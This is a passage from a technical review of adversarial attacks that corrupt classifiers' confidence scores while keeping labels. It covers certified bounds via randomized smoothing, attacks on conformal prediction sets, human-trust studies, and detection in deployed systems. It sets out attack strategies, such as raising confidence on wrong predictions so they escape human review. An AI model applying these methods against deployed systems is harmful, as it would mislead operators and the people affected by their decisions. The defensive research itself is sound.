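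The Mahalanobis detector had the best result on the query-based underconfidence attack, classifying 80.5% of the CIFAR-100 images correctly, but even that accuracy would cause problems in practice. If the detector makes both kinds of error equally often and one image in a thousand is under attack, it will flag about 195 ordinary images for each attacked image it receives, and it will miss about a fifth of the attacked ones.

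It is unclear how well the detectors would perform with better preparation. Obadinma and colleagues chose the best-performing settings for each case, which favours the defender, but they don't state whether they also retrained each detector on each type of confidence attack. If they trained only on ordinary attacks, retraining could raise the scores. Attacks designed to evade the detectors could lower them. None of the attacks tested here were designed to do so, though Carlini and Wagner used such attacks to defeat detection by dropout.

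Visually inspecting the network's attention didn't help either, because heat maps of the image regions behind each decision looked almost the same before and after an attack.

### Guaranteed bounds on one prediction

A defence that survives one attack may fail against a stronger one. A certificate avoids this problem by giving a mathematical limit that holds for every perturbation within a given budget. For large networks the usual method is randomized smoothing. In the version that *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) introduced for labels, the system adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. A slightly altered image produces nearly the same cloud of noisy copies, so the vote can change only a little. If the winning label has a share of at least $p_A$ of the votes, no perturbation with an $\ell_2$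 size below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can change it. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Counting votes discards the confidence, since a vote at 51% counts the same as one at 99%. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, average the softmax probabilities of the noisy copies instead. If the average for a class is $\bar{p}$, then after any perturbation of size $R$ or less it must lie between

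$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(\bar{p}) - \frac{R}{\sigma}\Big) \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(\bar{p}) + \frac{R}{\sigma}\Big)$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $R = 0.25$, an average confidence of 0.90 can fall to 0.78 or rise to 0.96, but no further.

These limits assume the worst about how the average came about. An average of 0.55 could mean that every noisy copy scored 0.55, or that 55% of them scored 1 and the rest scored 0. An attacker can do much more in the latter case by shifting the cloud towards the zeros. Kumar and colleagues therefore also use the full spread of scores. They pick levels $s_1 < s_2 < \dots < s_n$ and record the share $p_j$ of copies that score at least $s_j$. With $s_0 = 0$, the lower limit becomes

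$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j - s_{j-1})\,\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_j) - \frac{R}{\sigma}\Big)$$

If every copy scores 0.55, the limit stays at 0.55 for any perturbation, whereas the simpler formula allows a drop below 0.5 once $R$ exceeds about an eighth of $\sigma$. The system estimates these shares from a finite sample, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

Obadinma and colleagues tried smoothing on 100 CIFAR-100 images. The average lower limit on confidence did not differ dramatically between clean images and images with raised or lowered confidence. But the smoothed network was provably correct on 74% of clean images and 59% of those with lowered confidence. The attack had preserved the unsmoothed network's labels but left many images close to a decision boundary, where added noise can change the smoothed network's prediction.

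### Guaranteed bounds on calibration

Limits on individual predictions don't directly show how badly calibrated the whole system could become. Emde and colleagues combine them into a worst case for a set of predictions whose labels are also certified. For the top-label Brier score, the answer is exact. With every right prediction at its lower limit $l_i$ and every wrong one at its upper limit $u_i$, it is

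$$\max \mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[c_i\,(1-l_i)^2 + (1-c_i)\,u_i^2\Big]$$

Suppose one prediction is right, with a confidence of 0.8 and limits of 0.6 and 0.9, and another is wrong, with a confidence of 0.7 and limits of 0.5 and 0.85. The Brier score before an attack is (0.04 + 0.49)/2, or 0.27. The worst possible score, at confidences of 0.6 and 0.85, is (0.16 + 0.72)/2, or 0.44.

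ECE is harder because the worst confidence for one prediction depends on which others share its bin. With 2,000 predictions and 15 bins, there are up to $15^{2000}$ ways to assign predictions to bins. Emde and colleagues write the task as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each prediction and bin, one variable is 1 if the prediction is in that bin and 0 otherwise, and another gives the prediction's confidence. The solver starts by allowing fractional assignments, then alternates between improving the assignments and the confidences while gradually forcing the fractions to 0 or 1. It handles 7,000 predictions in under two minutes on one graphics card.

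The result is an estimate rather than a guarantee, because the solver finds a very bad arrangement of confidences but a worse one may exist. The estimate could also be too pessimistic, since the limits from smoothing may allow confidences that no real perturbation can produce.

The exact Brier result does provide a guaranteed ceiling. ECE is never larger than the average gap between confidence and correctness, and that average is never larger than the square root of the top-label Brier score. Therefore

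$$\max \mathrm{ECE} \;\le\; \sqrt{\max \mathrm{Brier}}$$

The estimates below are of the worst ECE at each $\ell_2$ radius, for three smoothed networks that also had adversarial training, on 500 ImageNet images. A dash means the network could not certify any predictions.

| Noise $\sigma$ | Accuracy guaranteed at 0.05 | Radius 0.05 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
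| 0.25 | 66.0% | 15.8% | 50.2% | – | – | – |
| 0.50 | 57.6% | 15.5% | 36.3% | 54.2% | – | – |
| 1.00 | 42.8% | 13.2% | 32.5% | 38.0% | 56.8% | 80.9% |

For the network with the most noise, the worst Brier score at radius 3 is 0.66, which limits ECE to 81.4%. The estimate of 80.9% is therefore almost exact. At radius 0.05 the limit is 44.4%, far above the estimate of 13.2%, so the true worst case is much less certain.

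More noise protects calibration at larger radii but makes the classifier less accurate. The noise level $\sigma$ also limits the certified radius. Emde and colleagues draw 100,000 noisy copies of each image for their main results, and with that many copies the radius can't exceed about $3.8\,\sigma$, even if every copy gets the same label.

These radii are small compared with the size of the attacks. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, so a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ size of 0.5, spread evenly, changes each value by a third of one colour level. An $\ell_\infty$ attack of 2/255, which raised an ordinary ResNet50's calibration error from 3.70% to 47.23%, can have an $\ell_2$ size of about 3. At that radius the certificate allows an error of about 81%, too high to be useful in practice.

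The guarantees also leave out any prediction whose label the system can't certify. At large radii, only the images that are easiest to protect remain, and an operator learns nothing about the calibration of the rest.

Certifying 500 images with 100,000 copies each takes 50 million runs of the network. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) identifies the time needed for prediction and certification as the main weakness of smoothing. It proposes reducing this time by deciding during sampling how many copies each image needs.

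### Sets of labels under attack

To build 90% label sets with conformal prediction, the operator runs the network on a separate calibration set and records the probability it gives each image's true label. With 99 calibration images, the 90th largest of these probabilities becomes the threshold $\tau$, and the set for each new image contains every class whose probability is at least $\tau$. The sets then contain the true label at least 90% of the time, provided that new images come from the same source as the calibration images, a condition that an attack breaks.

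Suppose $\tau$ is 0.15 and a network gives four classes probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03. The set contains the first two classes. An attacker who changes the probabilities to 0.30, 0.25, 0.23 and 0.22 keeps the same top class but puts all four classes in the set. If the true class is the second, the attacker can instead raise the top probability to 0.95, which removes the true class from the set.

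As long as the top label stays in every set, coverage can't fall below the classifier's accuracy. For an ImageNet classifier that is right 78% of the time, an overconfidence attack could reduce coverage from 90% to 78%. Spreading the probability over ten or more classes could reduce coverage further, because every class's probability might fall below 0.15, leaving the set empty.

Most attacks on conformal prediction do not hold the top label fixed. Their usual aim, according to *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024), is to exclude the true label. Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, aim at the size of the set instead. Their attack, OPSA, maximises

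$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(z_k - z_y)/T\big)}$$

where $z_y$ is the true class's logit and $T$ controls how sharply the formula distinguishes classes above and below it. The sum is roughly the number of classes that score at least as high as the true one, so the attacker doesn't need to know the defender's threshold. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a smaller version of ImageNet, OPSA produced larger sets than earlier attacks.

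OPSA gains most by pushing the true class to the bottom, which changes the top label whenever the network was correct. If the attacker had to keep a correct label, no other class could score above the true one, and the sum would be largest when all classes tied. Dang and colleagues aimed for the same even spread in their attack on classifiers for linked records. If only the top two classes tied, the set would usually contain two labels.

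A defender can restore the coverage guarantee by lowering the threshold to allow for the worst change an attacker could make. With smoothed probabilities, $\sigma = 0.5$ and a radius of 0.25, the bounds from Kumar and colleagues imply that a threshold of 0.15 must drop to about 0.06. The set in the example would then contain three labels instead of two, even without an attack. Bao and colleagues criticise existing robust methods for producing larger sets, which make the predictions less useful.

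If the attacker can tamper with the training or calibration data, the defender needs a different method. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) divides the calibration data into parts, builds a prediction set from each and keeps the classes that appear in enough of these sets, so one altered calibration example can affect only a limited share of them. The paper gives one guarantee that an attacker can't remove a class from the final set, which would create false certainty, and another that an attacker can't add one, which would create false doubt. For 90% sets, the guarantee against removal requires at least nine examples to remain in the smallest part after the attacker has deleted as many as the budget allows.

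## Evidence on the people and systems that act on confidence

The damage from a corrupted confidence score depends on how people or software use the score. Suppose a company uses a classifier on 1,000 cases. Acting on a wrong label costs 1, while a human review costs 0.1 and always finds the right answer. Accepting a prediction with confidence $\hat{p}$ costs $1-\hat{p}$ on average, so the company reviews every case with confidence below 0.9.

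The classifier is right on 900 cases. Before any attack, the company accepts 800 predictions, 8 of them wrong, and reviews the other 200, which contain the remaining 92 errors. The total cost is 8 + 20 = 28. An attacker who changes only the confidence can produce any of these results:

| Situation | Accepted | Errors accepted | Reviewed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 800 | 8 | 200 | 28 |
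| Every confidence raised above 0.9 | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Every confidence lowered below 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 100 |
| All errors accepted, number of reviews unchanged | 800 | 100 | 200 | 120 |
| High and low scores swapped, without true labels | 200 | 92 | 800 | 172 |
| Errors accepted, right answers reviewed | 100 | 100 | 900 | 190 |

Without confidence scores, the company could accept everything or review everything, and either would cost 100. Pushing every score in one direction therefore makes the scores useless but leaves the company no worse off than if it had none. Inverting them raises the cost to 190, so the company would do better to ignore them. An attacker who doesn't know the true labels can still do most of this damage by swapping high and low scores.

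Each unreviewed error adds 0.9 to the cost, while each unnecessary review adds 0.1. An attacker who can alter only a few inputs therefore does the most harm by raising confidence in wrong predictions.

### Lenders, hospitals and monitored models

In Galil and El-Yaniv's lending scenario, the lender grants loans only at high confidence. They point out that an ordinary attack might fail there even if it flipped the label, because an application pushed just across the decision boundary gets a low confidence score.

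Emde and colleagues extend the scenario to loan pricing. Suppose a borrower has a 5% chance of repaying nothing on a $100 loan, so the lender must charge about $5.26 in interest to break even. If an attack lowers the model's estimate of that chance to 1%, the lender charges $1.01 and loses about $4 on average. If an attack raises it to 10%, the lender asks for $11.11 and the borrower probably goes elsewhere.

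Ledda and colleagues describe, but did not test, a hospital scenario in which an attacker floods a doctor with needless checks. In the referral example, such an attack could also hide errors. If it flags all 1,000 cases and the staff have time to check only 200, a random choice will catch about 20 of the 100 errors. About 80 will get through, compared with 8 before the attack.

An attacker could instead worsen the model's calibration until the operator withdrew it, as Emde and colleagues suggest. The company in the referral example would then have to review everything, at a cost of 100 instead of 28. This attack works only if the operator measures calibration on the attacked inputs and learns their true labels fairly quickly. An operator who checks calibration on a separate, clean test set would have no reason to withdraw the model.

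All three scenarios are plausible, but the experiments behind them used public image datasets, with no lender or doctor making decisions.

### Whether people follow a more confident model

Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) ran the user study closest to a label-preserving attack, *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*. They asked 1,224 people to predict whether participants in speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. Each person made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and confidence, and then gave a final answer. Within each comparison, the model's labels were identical, but some people saw confidences between 0.5 and 0.8 and others between 0.8 and 1.

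Higher confidence scores changed people's beliefs much more than their behaviour. When the model was right on 55% of the first 20 cases, people who saw the higher scores rated its predictions as 7.2 points more likely to be correct, an effect of 0.72 standard deviations. The effect on how often they switched to the model's answer was 0.15 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that included zero.

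After the first 20 cases, participants learned how accurate the model had been on those cases. Rechkemmer and Yin report that in the next 20, confidence had an effect of 0.04 standard deviations on switching, while having seen 95% accuracy instead of 55% had an effect of 0.75. Obadinma and colleagues cite this study as evidence that people rely more on a model when its confidence is high. The results support an effect of confidence on people's beliefs, but only weakly support an effect on their behaviour.

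*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found a much larger effect on behaviour. In their first experiment, 126 people decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, with advice from a simulated AI that was always 70% accurate. The AI's average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

| Average confidence | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy from the advice |
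|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40.5% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (matches accuracy) | 57.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 69.6% | 7.2 points |

Moving the AI's average confidence by ten points in either direction changed people's adoption of its advice by roughly 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations and removed at least about 40% of the advice's benefit. People accepted more wrong advice when the AI was overconfident and rejected more correct advice when it was underconfident.

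The two studies most likely found different results because their participants had different information besides the confidence score. Rechkemmer and Yin reminded participants of the model's stated accuracy at every prediction, whereas Li and colleagues gave no feedback in this experiment, so the confidence score was the main clue to the AI's reliability. Each group in the photograph study had only 42 people, so the size of its effects is uncertain.

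People may also react more to differences between one model's scores than to their general level. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy asked 72 people to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants who saw the model's genuine, well-calibrated confidence adopted its answer more often when confidence was above 80%, even if they had to hand over the decision without seeing its prediction. Those who didn't see the confidence relied on the model about equally at every confidence level. An attacker who raised the confidence of a wrong answer from 60% to 95% would move it into the range where people tend to defer to the model.

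Showing participants the model's genuine confidence did not make their final decisions more accurate in that study. The participants were right 65% of the time on their own and the model 75%, and the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for the people. When low confidence led participants to use their own judgement, it was no better than the model's. Scrambling the scores might therefore have had little effect on their accuracy, although inverting the scores could still have led them to follow the model when it was wrong.

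*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, found that confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to the AI's answer, and that its effect depended substantially on the quality of the AI's explanation. A corrupted score may therefore do less harm when people can also judge the reasons for an answer.

*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own decisions moved towards the confidence the AI displayed, while their accuracy stayed the same. An attack that raised the displayed score could therefore make a reviewer more certain of their own mistaken judgement.

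### How people read the number

People don't take a displayed probability at face value. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, model the accuracy $v$ that a person expects when an AI displays confidence $c$ as

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

where $b$ is the person's general trust in the AI and $w$ is how strongly they respond to its confidence. Someone with $b = 0$ and $w = 1$ believes the number exactly. At the start of their experiment, the average person had a $b$ of 0.60 and a $w$ of 0.69, and so expected about 65% accuracy at a displayed confidence of 50%.

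This gives a rough idea of how an attack would look to a new user. The underconfidence attack by Obadinma and colleagues cut a ResNet-50's mean confidence from 0.916 to 0.465, while its accuracy stayed at 88%. A person with the average starting values would expect an accuracy of about 90% before the attack and 62% after it. The starting values differed widely between people, and the experiment used a different task, so real reactions could be quite different.

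Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, use a different curve, from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh risks:

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\big(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}}$$

With their value for $\gamma$ of 0.71, a stated 90% feels like about 79% and a stated 99% like about 95%. Raising confidence from 90% to 99% would feel like a rise of about 16 points rather than 9, so an overconfidence attack near the top of the scale could have more influence than its size suggests.

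They tested the idea with rain forecasts and loan decisions. In the rain task, 150 people saw a forecast and said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. Recalibrating the model cut its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.089 to 0.008, but people's decisions followed the forecasts significantly more closely only when the system also adjusted the recalibrated numbers for the way people perceive probabilities. The method did not appear to change how much people said they trusted the model. Lay users may therefore hardly react to a calibration error of a few points, but the attacks on image classifiers often caused errors several times larger.

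### Whether people notice and adapt

Most people in the photograph study failed to notice the false confidence and thought the scores were about right. When asked whether the AI was underconfident, overconfident or well calibrated, only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident AI answered correctly, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing.

In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants at the start how the AI was calibrated and gave them feedback during ten practice tasks. About three-quarters then identified the miscalibration, but their decisions did not improve significantly. The AI's advice raised accuracy by 12.5 points when the AI was calibrated, 8.0 when it was overconfident and 7.0 when it was underconfident. People who were warned about the overconfident AI accepted less of its wrong advice but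 also rejected more of its right advice. They had lost trust in its predictions as well as its confidence scores, although the predictions were as accurate as before. A warning that someone has tampered with the scores could have the same side effect.

With repeated feedback, people can learn to correct for some kinds of false confidence. Li and Steyvers asked 200 people to judge from an AI's confidence alone whether its answer was right, and told them the truth after each of 50 trials. The AI was right half the time. For one group, its confidence was reversed, so that higher confidence meant a lower chance of being right, as it would after a fully successful maximum miscalibration attack.

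| AI's confidence | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People shown the reversed scores at first did worse than chance. By the end their average was well above chance, but 44% of them had still not learned the reversal, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. The fitted model suggests that the non-learners ended up ignoring the AI's confidence ($w$ close to zero), while the learners gave it a strong negative weight.

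These were unusually good conditions for learning. An ideal observer would have used the confidence scores to tell right answers from wrong ones 97% of the time, and the reversal never stopped. An attacker who altered only some inputs would give people a mixture of normal and reversed scores, which should be much harder to learn. A reviewer may also not find out for months, or ever, whether an accepted prediction was right.

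### Lost trust after the attack ends

False confidence can keep doing harm after the scores return to normal. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues ran a betting game with 297 people. Each player saw 60 answers from a simulated AI, each shown with the AI's confidence, judged whether each answer was right, and bet up to 10 cents on that judgement. The questions had made-up premises, so players could not rely on their own knowledge.

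For one group, answers 11 to 15 were all wrong and had confidences between 70% and 100%. Players in this group bet 5 cents on average and judged 78% of answers correctly, compared with 7 cents and 89% in a control group. After the bad answers, they earned 4.0 cents per question instead of 5.2. Five right answers with very low confidence reduced earnings to 4.2 cents. When the confidently wrong answers were all on one kind of question, such as mathematics, players also bet less on the other kind.

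This experiment changed the AI's accuracy as well as its confidence. The AI was normally right 70% of the time, so five answers would usually contain one or two errors, but here all five were wrong. Part of the lost trust may therefore be a reaction to the extra errors. Players may also have been more shocked than they would be with a real model, because in the normal stretches every answer with a confidence above 55% was right, which gave them good reason to treat high confidence as a guarantee.

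ECE was nearly the same in every group, so it would not have revealed the problem. The rules that generated the normal answers imply an ECE of about 0.27 even without interference, because the AI was always right at 70% confidence and always wrong at 30%. Five bad answers out of 60 barely changed the ECE but reduced players' later earnings by almost a quarter.

None of these user studies tested an adversarial attack on a deployed model. The researchers chose or generated the confidence scores, and the participants were mostly online workers playing for small sums. A radiologist or loan officer has more expertise and more at stake, and may rely on the score less, or may rely on it more when the workload is heavy. The studies show how people can respond to false confidence, but not how often an attacker could cause those responses in practice.

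### Software that stops early or asks a larger model

A person might become suspicious of a confidence score, but software that accepts any score above 0.9 will do so even if an attacker has inflated it. The attack on SelectiveNet exploited a rule of this kind and let many more errors through without changing any labels.

Other software uses confidence to save computing time. An early-exit network has extra classifiers attached to its intermediate layers and stops at the first one whose confidence is high enough. A routing system sends each query to a small model and passes it to a larger one only if the small model's confidence is low. Lowering confidence makes either system use more computation, and raising it makes the system stop at a weaker classifier or model.

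In a variant of the 1,000-case referral example, a large model replaces the human reviewer and corrects 72 of the 92 errors it receives. The small model costs 1 unit per query and the large one costs 20. Without an attack, the system spends 5,000 units and makes 28 errors. If an attacker lowers the small model's confidence on every query, the total rises to 21,000 units, while accuracy probably stays about the same or improves. If the attacker raises confidence on every query, the total falls to 1,000 units, but the system makes 100 errors.

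The small model's labels are the same in all three cases, but the system's answers differ, so an attack that preserves one component's labels can still change the output of the whole system. Monitoring the final answers would reveal the rise from 28 errors to 100, but monitoring the small model's accuracy would not. An attack that only wastes computing time would increase the computing bill, though an operator might attribute the increase to harder queries.

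### Detecting an attack on a working system

Galil and El-Yaniv, Ledda and colleagues, Emde and colleagues, and Obadinma and colleagues attacked research models on public data. Their experiments show that the attacks are feasible, but not that anyone has used one against a deployed system.

An operator who monitored only accuracy could easily miss such an attack. In the referral example, accuracy is 90% in every row of the table. A jump from 200 reviews to 900 would attract attention, but the attacker can avoid this by raising the confidence of the 92 errors under review and lowering that of 92 correct answers. The company still reviews 200 cases but now accepts 100 errors instead of 8.

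The company could detect this attack from its reviewers' records. The reviewers correct 92 of the 200 predictions they check before the attack and none afterwards. The company could track this correction rate without extra labeling, because the reviewers already determine the right answers. It could also review a random sample of accepted predictions, where the error rate would rise from 1% to 12.5%.

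A lender would have more difficulty, because it learns whether people repay only if it grants them loans. It would eventually notice more defaults among approved applicants, but not the good applicants it had refused because of falsely low confidence. The defaults could also have other causes, such as a weaker economy or an outdated model. To tell whether an attack was responsible, the lender would need trustworthy copies of the original applications, so that it could run them through the model again and compare the scores.
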